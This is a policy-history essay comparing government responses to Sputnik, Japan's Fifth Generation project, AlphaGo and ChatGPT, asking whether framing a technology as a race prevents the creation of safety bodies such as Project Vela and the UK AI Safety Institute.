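In the same speech of 7 November, Eisenhower named Killian his special assistant for science and technology and gave him a committee of eminent scientists. The committee already existed under another name in the Office of Defense Mobilization. According to the American Institute of Physics, Eisenhower upgraded it and moved it to the White House.

In May 1959 the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed its work since Sputnik in 37 items. Eisenhower had promoted the committee to help the country catch up, and many of the items concern missiles, submarines and warning of attack. But at least ten concern limits on arms, the earliest from January 1958, three months after the launch.

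The idea of a test ban predated Sputnik. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew. Eisenhower discussed a moratorium with his advisers that May, and Adlai Stevenson, his opponent in the 1956 election, strongly supported a ban. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the bombs, fervently supported testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the Commission.

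Two things broke the stalemate in 1958. At the end of March the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure. The president also had his own scientists, whose advice he could weigh against that of the Commission's scientists. In January the National Security Council had called for a study of whether anyone could monitor a ban and what each side would lose by it. The physicist Hans Bethe led the working group, which reported in March that monitoring was feasible, though small underground explosions would be hard to detect. The State Department's *Conclusions of the Ad Hoc Working Group* show that the group did not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage. The science advisers went further at a meeting in Puerto Rico in April, concluding that a ban would leave the United States with a technical superiority it could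 not otherwise maintain, and that it should seek an agreement as soon as its next series of tests was over.

This argument about relative position favoured restraint. A country that is ahead can want to stop a race to protect its lead, so seeing a rivalry as a race does not always make people want to speed up, even when they care mainly about who is ahead. Concern for prestige could also favour a ban. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, asked in April 1958 whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". The science advisers later warned the president that much of the world might blame America if the talks failed. Herter passed the warning on to the new head of the Atomic Energy Commission in *Letter From Herter to McCone*.

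Eisenhower's motives were mixed. He hoped that inspections would get qualified observers into the Soviet Union, a motive that came from the rivalry. But when Strauss complained to him in August 1958 about the decision to stop testing, Eisenhower replied that the Commission's policy offered no prospect except an endless arms race, which would have worried him even if the United States had been ahead.

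Eisenhower's offer to suspend nuclear testing rested on the work of the Conference of Experts, where scientists from both sides met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to detect secret tests. James Fisk, one of the science advisers, chaired the American delegation. The experts considered air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals, and proposed a network of 170 control posts, which they thought could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not make clear who would staff the posts or who would decide on inspections. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October, after all three countries had hurried through a last round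 of tests.

Sputnik probably made the moratorium come sooner, by giving Eisenhower advisers who could assure him that a ban was worth having and could be verified. It did not cause the moratorium, because Eisenhower would have faced pressure from fallout and the Soviet announcement anyway.

The science advisers studied limits on rockets, the technology Sputnik had displayed, as well as on nuclear explosions. A group under the chemist George Kistiakowsky reported in March 1958 that long-range rockets could almost certainly be detected as they left the atmosphere, but that it would be very difficult to tell a military rocket from a peaceful one. Peaceful launches could supply the information needed for a weapon, and if the Soviet Union had already developed its missile, a ban on tests would not stop it from deploying a force. No agreement on rocket tests followed. Rivalry may have played a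 part, but the practical obstacle Kistiakowsky's group had found would have existed between friendlier governments too.

Sputnik had more to do with a second Geneva conference, on surprise attack, than with the test ban. Eisenhower was already concerned about surprise attack in 1955, when he proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. The danger became more urgent once the Soviet Union had shown that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach America. In June 1958 Dulles asked the science advisers to look into it, and the conference opened in November, with Kistiakowsky and another adviser, Jerome Wiesner, in the American delegation. It ended in December without an agreement.

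### Project Vela

The experts' monitoring plan soon ran into two problems. High-altitude explosions in the summer of 1958 showed how hard it would be to detect tests far above the earth. That autumn, Hardtack II, an American series of underground tests, suggested that many more earthquakes than expected would look like explosions. The second problem resulted partly from a mistake. Burr and Montford explain that Air Force analysts had significantly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that their work was so secret that no one found the error for years.

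Killian appointed two panels, one on seismology and one on high altitudes, and in March 1959 both recommended more research. In April he met John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, to decide who would do the work. The Atomic Energy Commission had the expertise, but too many of its people opposed any restriction on testing, so the Defense Department took the lead. On 2 September 1959 the Secretary of Defense assigned the work to ARPA. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, had been ARPA's first chief scientist and wanted to keep the moratorium going. He later recalled rebutting one claim after another that the country had to resume testing.

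ARPA's Project Vela began with seven tasks, nearly all of them about underground explosions. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes it towards some places and pulls it away from others, so analysts need comparable readings from many stations to tell the two apart. ARPA therefore paid for standard seismographs around the world, and within a few years it had upgraded about a hundred stations. Robert Sproull, its director from 1963 to 1965, compared seismologists' earlier instruments to those of the 18th century. ARPA also set off underground explosions to study their signals, tested the kind of station the Geneva experts had proposed, and looked for ways to inspect a suspicious site. Some of the results went directly to the negotiators. *Vela Uniform Inspection and Control Recommendations*, for example, was a paper on underground tests written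 for the talks with the Soviet Union.

The satellites were more controversial. York thought they would be very expensive, and he dismissed the idea that the Soviet Union would test bombs behind the moon as nonsense. The Secretary of Defense approved only a modest research programme at the end of 1960. The revised plan of 1961 was to spend some $67 million launching ten satellites in pairs to find out whether they could detect explosions in space. The first pair went up on 16 October 1963, as Sandia Lab News (2023) recounts, and met that aim at once. By mid-1965 it had worked for three times as long as its designers had intended. ARPA postponed the remaining launches to improve the instruments, and later satellites could also observe explosions in the atmosphere. By 1970, when ARPA handed the programme over, it had cost about $155 million, but the country had a working system for monitoring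 nuclear tests.

Vela also helped to make a treaty acceptable at home. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The first Vela satellites were launched ten weeks after the signing, although DARPA's *Vela* gives the gap as three days, so nobody could yet rely on them when the governments agreed. The prospect of having them may have been enough to win support. Sproull believed that there would have been no treaty without ARPA's work, because the military chiefs had to be able to tell Congress that it was safe. He was not a neutral judge of his own agency, but Burr and Montford also report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff made better American monitoring one of the conditions of their support.

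ARPA thus had a mix of purposes within two years of its founding. According to *DARPA*, a history of the agency's first sixty years, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests dominated its work for about 15 years. Even Vela, the test-detection programme, had a second use. American intelligence also used its satellites to learn about French and Chinese tests, information that a government interested only in its rivals would have wanted anyway.

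Keeping Vela, a safety project, inside the Defense Department eventually caused trouble. In 1971 newspapers reported a breakthrough in detecting underground tests, based on an ARPA official's optimistic summary of a scientific meeting. ARPA withdrew the summary and issued a more cautious one. Senator Clifford Case accused ARPA of suppressing evidence that would help a complete test ban, and proposed moving Vela to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That agency did not want the project, which cost about as much as all its other work, and in May 1972 the Senate rejected the move by 45 votes to 33. Case had a point about the direction of the research. ARPA gave much attention to ways of hiding a test and said much less in public about why they might not work in the Soviet Union. The stated aim had also changed, from building a detection system as soon as practicable to providing data for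 whatever the government decided. Yet hardly anyone had questioned Vela's objectivity in the decade before the dispute. ARPA had been planning to close the project but had to promise to continue it.

Vela came out of the test-ban talks, but it relied on ARPA, which was created in response to Sputnik. By 1959 ARPA had money and quick procedures, and it did not belong to any of the armed services. An institution set up for speed can also serve safety if someone in charge wants it to, as York did.

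### Outer space, arms control and the treaties

At disarmament talks in London in August 1957, weeks before Sputnik, the United States and its allies proposed studying how inspectors could verify that objects sent through outer space were peaceful. A year later the State Department asked the science advisers about joint space projects with the Soviet Union, and they supported a cooperative programme. The United Nations General Assembly created a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in December 1958 and made it permanent in 1959. Sputnik hastened this, though perhaps not by much, since both countries had promised a satellite by the end of 1958 and an American one would have raised the same questions about the right to fly over other countries.

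The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came out of that committee's work and forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It does not forbid missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets, the weapon that had frightened Americans in 1957. By 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union had years of experience with satellites, and Sputnik had raised the subject more than it had caused the agreement.

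The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy established in September 1961, had a less direct link to Sputnik. Sputnik had put science advisers in the White House, and in the spring of 1959 they recommended a sustained programme of research on arms limitation. Killian, in *Letter From Killian to Herter*, attributed their conviction to preparing for the Geneva talks on testing and surprise attack, which had shown that the government did not understand the technical problems well enough. A new president then had to adopt the idea of a permanent agency.

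The Limited Test Ban Treaty had the least to do with Sputnik. The testing moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Burr and Montford attribute the later agreement to fear of fallout, the near-war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy's worry that China and many other countries would soon have the bomb.

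Rivalry did affect the treaty. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that America could keep its superiority only by testing energetically in every environment, and they accepted the treaty on conditions that protected further testing. Underground explosions remained legal and became routine. The immediate reason for this exception, however, was that the United States wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Khrushchev would allow, and neither side would compromise. People who cared most about the race helped to limit what the safety agreement covered, but the case contradicts the stronger claim that a race stops governments from creating safety bodies.

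### Two years or ten

By 4 October 1959, two years after Sputnik, the United States had ARPA, NASA and the education act on the side of speed. On the side of safety, it had a halt in nuclear testing, a negotiation in Geneva and a temporary committee at the United Nations. Vela began almost exactly at the two-year mark. ARPA had received the assignment a month earlier but did not issue its first work order until October, and the public heard about it only in May 1960. The two sides differed more in how durable their measures were than in how many they had. The two agencies were permanent and had hundreds of millions of dollars, while the moratorium was a promise that any of the three governments could withdraw, as one of them did.

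Extending the period to ten years after Sputnik adds the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the test ban, the Vela satellites and the Outer Space Treaty, signed in January 1967 and in force six days after the tenth anniversary of the launch. By then the United States had laws and an agency devoted to restraint. Its commitment to speed had not weakened, since Kennedy had committed the country to landing on the moon and NASA was spending nearly $6 billion a year by 1966. But the longer period also includes the first man in space, the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and two changes of president. The Cuban crisis especially made people afraid of nuclear war itself, whoever started it, so the 1963 test ban may reflect a danger frame more than the delayed effects of a rivalry frame.

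The shorter record is therefore the better evidence about Sputnik, although it understates how many safety measures a government can eventually build during a race. Even in that shorter period, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons about thirteen months after the launch, while it was still behind in the widely watched space race.

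## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project and AlphaGo lead governments to build?

Japan's Fifth Generation project led governments in the United States, Britain and the rest of Western Europe to spend more on computer research. None of them founded a safety body in response, but hardly anyone was asking for one, so the case is weak evidence on whether rivalry crowds out safety. China's 2017 AI plan is a better test. Many people trace the plan to the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The Chinese government used the plan to set targets both for leading the world in AI and for regulating it.

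### Japan's plan and the American book about it

In October 1981, Japan announced plans for computers with many processors working on a problem at once. The designers also chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon research agency DARPA, thought that Japan mainly wanted computers that could translate, because its language put it at a constant disadvantage with Western countries. Roland and Shiman (2002) report his view in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished.

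Japan invited Britain to take part in the project rather than treating it purely as a contest. A delegation of British officials, academics and businesspeople attended the October conference to explore joining.

The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum saw Japan's project as a threat. He worked on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem such as diagnosing an illness. After visiting Japan, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 arguing that the Japanese were about to dominate AI, as they had other American inventions, and that Americans had not noticed. They thought the stakes went far beyond computer sales. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine version of their argument, began with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who taught that knowledge is power in war. If that is right, countries gain power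 of every kind by building machines that can reason with knowledge, and lose it by falling behind.

Other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but he was persuasive in Congress. He told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable, and suggested DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond. He was recommending more money for an agency that supported his field and had funded his own research for years, though his alarm may still have been sincere.

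### What governments paid for

| Response | Start | Money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | Opened September 1983 | $300 million over eight years, from member companies | Pool companies' long-term research |
| National Cooperative Research Act, United States | 1984 | None | Reduce the antitrust risk of joint research |
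| Strategic Computing, United States | Approved December 1983 | About $600 million planned for five years; $1 billion spent over ten | Intelligent machines for the armed forces |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1984 | £350 million, about £200 million of it from the government | Keep British information technology competitive |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units in its first phase, half from the Community | Help European companies compete with American and Japanese ones |

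MCC shows how seriously business took Japan, but it was a private consortium, not a government response. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that Japan would take American advances to market first, and he warned the presidents of computer companies. Partly because of him, William Norris of Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida in early 1982, where they formed MCC. Members paid an entry fee, chose which research to support and let their scientists work together. Roland and Shiman describe MCC as an attempt to get some of the benefits of Japan's industry ministry without direct government intervention, and many of the founding companies were wary of taking any federal money.

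The government contributed by changing the law. A company that loses a private antitrust case in the United States normally pays three times the damage it caused. The 1984 act reduced this to the actual damage for research ventures that registered with the government, and more than 173 had done so by 1991. MCC had opened a year before the act, so companies were already willing to take some legal risk, though IBM and AT&T had reportedly stayed out because of their recent antitrust troubles. The act was the closest any government came to giving up oversight in response to Japan. But antitrust law protects customers and competitors from collusion, and relaxing it for joint research did not make computers more dangerous.

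Britain first explored cooperation with Japan, but talks between the British computer maker ICL and Japan's Fujitsu suggested that the two countries could work together only in narrow areas. Britain then built its own programme, Alvey, in which British companies and universities collaborated on subjects including expert systems. Alvey resembled the Japanese project both in its subjects and in having rival companies do joint research.

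Japan's announcement had less influence on ESPRIT. The European Commission had proposed a common response to new information technologies in November 1979, almost two years before the conference in Tokyo, and it was worried about American companies as well as Japanese ones. The Fifth Generation project made the proposal more urgent, but the case for it would have been strong anyway.

Gaines recalled that Western research quickly shifted to match the Japanese programme. The American, British and European authorities all saw Japan mainly as a competitor, and all funded research. But no government saw the same announcement as a danger, so there is none to compare them with.

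### Was Japan the reason for Strategic Computing or the excuse?

Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's computing office since 1979, wanted money for a large new programme for reasons that predated the Japanese shock. He thought that microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that the budget cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers without enough to do. When Cooper became DARPA's director in 1981 and asked his staff for ideas, Kahn suggested the programme. Cooper received the suggestion that autumn, just as Japan was presenting its own programme.

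The stated reasons for the proposal changed with each draft. In September 1982 Kahn justified the cost by competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI. He called AI the last bastion of American leadership in computing. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main rival in the proposal. DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), that October, and the executive summary does not mention Japan. It explains that American forces relied on computers to "hold the field against larger forces", and that existing machines could not adapt when an enemy did something unexpected.

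DARPA illustrated the problem with a radar used in a recent conflict, which had been programmed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar tried to track the centre of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct it. DARPA wanted machines that could handle unexpected situations like this, and it chose three projects to drive the research: a vehicle that could find its own way across country, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-planning system for the commander of an aircraft carrier group.

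Japan was more prominent in Cooper's dealings with Congress. Both he and Kahn had visited the country and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and on the wrong technical path. Cooper nevertheless used the Japanese threat in private meetings with legislators. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to the historians. He had little trouble persuading them. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more.

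Roland and Shiman say four things combined to produce the programme: Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese project, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They think it is futile to guess whether the programme would have existed without any one of them. Their evidence suggests, however, that the Japanese project had little to do with why DARPA wanted the programme or what went into it, and more to do with why Congress approved the money so readily when the House was resisting much of Reagan's military spending.

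Japan was therefore largely a pretext for DARPA, but it was a real reason for some of the people who controlled the budget. This fits John McCarthy's remark that Western scientists were using Japan to spur on their governments, since presenting Japan as a rival helped to fund an idea that already existed. DARPA also cited the Soviet army as a justification, so rivalry would have been part of its case even without Japan.

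The fear turned out to be exaggerated, as Japan did not overtake the United States in AI. The New York Times reported that one benefit of Japan's project was training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. DARPA did not build its thinking machines either. It gradually shifted to faster computers, and Strategic Computing ended in June 1993.

### The critics of military computing

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a private American group, is the nearest thing to a safety body in this history. It began as an electronic discussion group at a Xerox research centre in California in October 1981, the same month as the Japanese conference, but its members were worried about computers starting a nuclear war. The group chose its name in June 1982 and incorporated in March 1983, about a month before DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress. It was therefore not a response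 to either programme, although Strategic Computing soon became one of its main targets.

The members expected the research to produce "killer robots", whatever its individual projects were about, because DARPA had designed the whole programme around weapons and other military uses. They doubted that a computer could tell an enemy from a friendly soldier or a child. They also objected to giving computers any control over nuclear weapons. Reagan had announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, only weeks before DARPA went to Congress, and many critics thought that Strategic Computing was secretly part of it. Any such shield would depend on a vast program that nobody could test under real conditions, and an error in that program might start a nuclear war.

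Roland and Shiman found no evidence that the programme was a front for missile defence. Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon both distrusted the missile defence programme and helped to move it out of DARPA. But the critics had some reason to be suspicious. Cooper had linked the two programmes more than once in testimony, and DARPA's plan gave missile defence as an extreme example of a task that would require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. DARPA also acknowledged that commanders were particularly worried about what autonomous systems would do as a crisis turned into a war, when the rules for opening fire might change quickly.

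These worries also reached Congress. When Cooper testified about missile defence, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how the president could make an informed decision in the short time after a Soviet launch. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and grew irritated. Biden said he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". None of this led to a regulator. The accusation that DARPA was building walking war machines made Strategic Computing more attractive to military officers, and the group's opposition increased the programme's credibility in the Pentagon.

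Some people in the early 1980s did see a danger in AI, mainly in its use in weapons. A government could have written rules for such weapons, as the Pentagon did in 2012 when it issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. Far fewer people worried about civilian expert systems. A program that helped a doctor choose an antibiotic could give bad advice, just as a textbook could, and few people thought it needed its own agency. Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two eminent engineers who dissented from parts of a Defense Science Board study of AI, objected that the technology was less ready than DARPA claimed and did not warn that it might work too well.

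As far as the record shows, no government rejected a serious proposal for a safety body. The Fifth Generation case therefore supports only the weakest version of the claim, that seeing a technology as a race and creating bodies to speed up its development tend to occur together.

### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

By 2016 people had many more worries about AI, and the next shock came from a working system, AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned London company DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, popularised the idea that AlphaGo had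 been China's Sputnik moment.

The comparison is attractive because Go is an ancient Chinese game and a foreign program had beaten China's best player in China. The plan also came only sixteen months after the first match, and many Chinese people first paid attention to AI after watching the games.

China's State Council completed its AI plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after AlphaGo last defeated Ke Jie. That is too soon for the match to have prompted a national strategy covering everything from chips to agriculture. The match against Lee Sedol came early enough to have done so, but the government had already named AI as a priority in July 2015, in its "Internet Plus" policy for bringing digital technology into the rest of the economy. A three-year AI programme followed in May 2016, only two months after the Lee Sedol match, and the 2017 plan built on both policies.

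The State Council's stated reasons were also broader than a lost game of Go. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) opens with a section on China's strategic situation that mentions neither Go nor AlphaGo. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were issuing national strategies for it. The White House had published one in October 2016. China may have been answering another government's plan, much as Western governments had answered Japan's, and its own plan later alarmed Washington. The other reasons were domestic. Economic growth had slowed, the population was ageing, and officials hoped AI would improve public services and help them maintain social stability.

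Official documents often omit the real reasons for a policy, so the lack of any mention of AlphaGo doesn't prove that it was unimportant. The match with Lee Sedol probably helped people who already wanted a national AI policy get the attention of senior leaders. If so, it was a smaller cause than Sputnik was for ARPA, which had no comparable policy behind it. There is much clearer evidence that China's government saw AI as a rivalry than that AlphaGo influenced it. The State Council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" and measured China against its competitors. It wrote that China was second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips.

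### Capability and regulation in one plan

The State Council set targets for three dates. The industry figures cover only the core AI business. The targets that include related industries were much larger, rising to 10 trillion yuan for 2030.

| By | Capability | Core AI industry | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
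| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | More than 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, ethical norms and policy systems; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

A government can therefore plan for a race and for regulation in the same document. The State Council listed dangers that would matter whoever owned the technology, including lost jobs and violations of privacy, and wanted officials to prepare for them while "vigorously developing AI". Rivalry may even have given it a reason to write rules. Its description of how developed countries were competing included standards and regulations alongside technology and talent. On that view, a country can gain an advantage by writing rules early.

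Japan's competitors in the 1980s and the Chinese leadership in 2017 all saw a contest, but only the Chinese planned to regulate AI. Part of the explanation must be that by then there were familiar complaints about AI for a government to address. Another part is that the Chinese government had its own reasons to want control, and rules made for that purpose could protect the state from its citizens as well as guarding against harm from AI. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and DigiChina translated the target for 2025 as "AI security assessment and control capabilities". The State Council also hoped AI would help officials to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and react to them in time.

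The regulatory targets were also vaguer than the industrial ones. The State Council set a target for the size of the industry at every stage, but it did not say which laws it wanted or what an assessment should test. In 2020 an official could tell whether the industry had reached 150 billion yuan far more easily than whether the government had "initially" established ethical norms "in some areas".

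By a generous reading, China met the first of these targets early. A government committee of experts published principles for responsible AI in June 2019, and fuller ethical norms followed in September 2021. Neither was binding, and the binding rules that came later covered one use at a time. China regulated recommendation algorithms from March 2022, computer-generated images, audio and video from January 2023, and generative AI from later that year. Two years after Lee Sedol's defeat, the same interval used to compare the other shocks, China had a national plan for AI but none of these rules.

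By 2025 China had several binding regulations and could require companies to have their systems assessed, which is more than most countries could do. But it had still not passed the general AI law that the government had put on its agenda in 2023. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* lists new rules on labelling AI-generated content and draft measures for managing AI ethics among the developments of 2025. The government continued to promise both speed and safety. The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) speaks of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, almost the same words that the State Council had used eight years earlier.

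The targets for spreading AI remained more exact. In August 2025, while the ethics measures were still a draft, the government issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" policy. According to Mondaq, the government wanted the use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

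## Why did ChatGPT lead to safety bodies as well as a rush to compete?

Within two years of ChatGPT's release, Britain and the United States had founded institutes to test AI models, the European Union had adopted rules for the most powerful ones, and China had issued binding regulations for chatbots. Britain was also paying for supercomputers, and the United States was keeping advanced chips from China. The British case is the most useful for testing the effect of frames, because one body was first tasked with building national capability and, about six months later, with testing for danger.

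### A taskforce for national capability

Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for a few weeks when ChatGPT appeared, and he was looking for economic growth. In a March 2023 white paper, his ministers wrote that it would be premature to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, because rules might stifle innovation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes this as continuing the "pro-innovation" approach of Boris Johnson's government after Brexit.

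The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce the same month and gave it £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would build "sovereign" capabilities and make the country globally competitive. The money was for foundation model infrastructure and AI in public services, with the first trials due within six months. Safety was already part of the plan, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called safety the greatest capability the country could develop. But the taskforce's main task was to speed up AI development and use. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) presented it as a way to boost sovereignty and competitiveness, and the spending plans support that reading.

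Ministers mostly talked about growth and better public services, and did not name a rival. But they also wanted sovereign capability, which would have made little sense if Britain had already owned the leading models. Their framing combined mild rivalry with considerable optimism.

A famous open letter had already failed to change the government's plan. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published it in March to call for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The British signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technology investor Ian Hogarth. A Conservative MP cited the letter in Parliament to argue for more active regulation. The government still presented the taskforce a month later mainly as a source of national strength.

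### How the task changed

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Under the statement, the taskforce was both to use AI to improve public services and to advance approaches to AI safety.

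TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety published that declaration on 30 May, after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations. Either way, the joint statement confirms that the company heads discussed extreme risks with him before he restated the taskforce's purpose.

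In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak said the £100 million for the taskforce meant Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government." Seven weeks earlier, the same money had been for infrastructure and public services. He also announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models, and that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 18 June he appointed Hogarth, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the months before the summit.

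In those seven weeks, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks, the G7 countries had discussed AI safety, and the heads of the leading companies had publicly compared their own product to nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). It is impossible to say which of these mattered most, but the order of events supports the claim that framing a technology as dangerous can change what a government builds. Sunak had the same budget and taskforce as in April but gave a new reason for them.

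However, he also saw safety as something Britain could lead in. He told technology companies that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and in the same speech promised to make it the best place in the world to start a technology business. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that Britain did not expect to match America or China in building models. It could still try to be first at testing them, so national ambition as well as fear may have led Sunak to promote safety.

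On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth justified the change by citing the risks that "frontier" models, the most capable ones, might bring, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a team that could evaluate risk, with no mention of sovereign capability. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hogarth praised his civil service director for "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Like ARPA when it took on nuclear test detection, the taskforce used methods designed for speed to do safety work.

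### What the British institute can do

Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, which opened on 2 November, the second day of the summit. In the foreword to her department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), Donelan called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In her comparison, humanity had been surprised by a technology it had made itself, not by a rival. The word "Sputnik" is therefore no more reliable than "race" as a sign of a rivalry frame.

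The government kept pursuing the taskforce's original purpose. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute kept the safety research and testing, while the department took over finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities. Even in its last months, the taskforce had helped to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Britain had given each task its own office rather than choosing safety over speed.

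The AI Safety Institute grew quickly. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. Nearly a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The government promised to continue the institute's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the need remained. TIME put the institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart.

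The institute was well funded but had weak powers. DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. It depended on the companies for access to their models, and the promise of June 2023 had left open what "access" meant. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone could use to copy it. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request once they realised that they could run most of their tests through an ordinary chat interface.

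They still worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and that testers would not enter classified information. Testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert help with the first can probably help with the second. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It often kept secret both the results and any changes the companies made, so outsiders could not tell whether the testing had made a model safer.

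The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is still in this position in late 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it tests the most powerful models before release and was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that the AI Security Institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it then put off introducing them. In October 2026, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, found that the institute's situation was still delicate as calls for regulation grew.

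### Summits, institutes and the European rules

Sunak used the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, to spread the danger frame. Two weeks earlier, he was urging other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He also invited China, against the wishes of hawks in his party, because an agreement without China would have meant much less. China, the United States and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and promised to cooperate on understanding them. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio.

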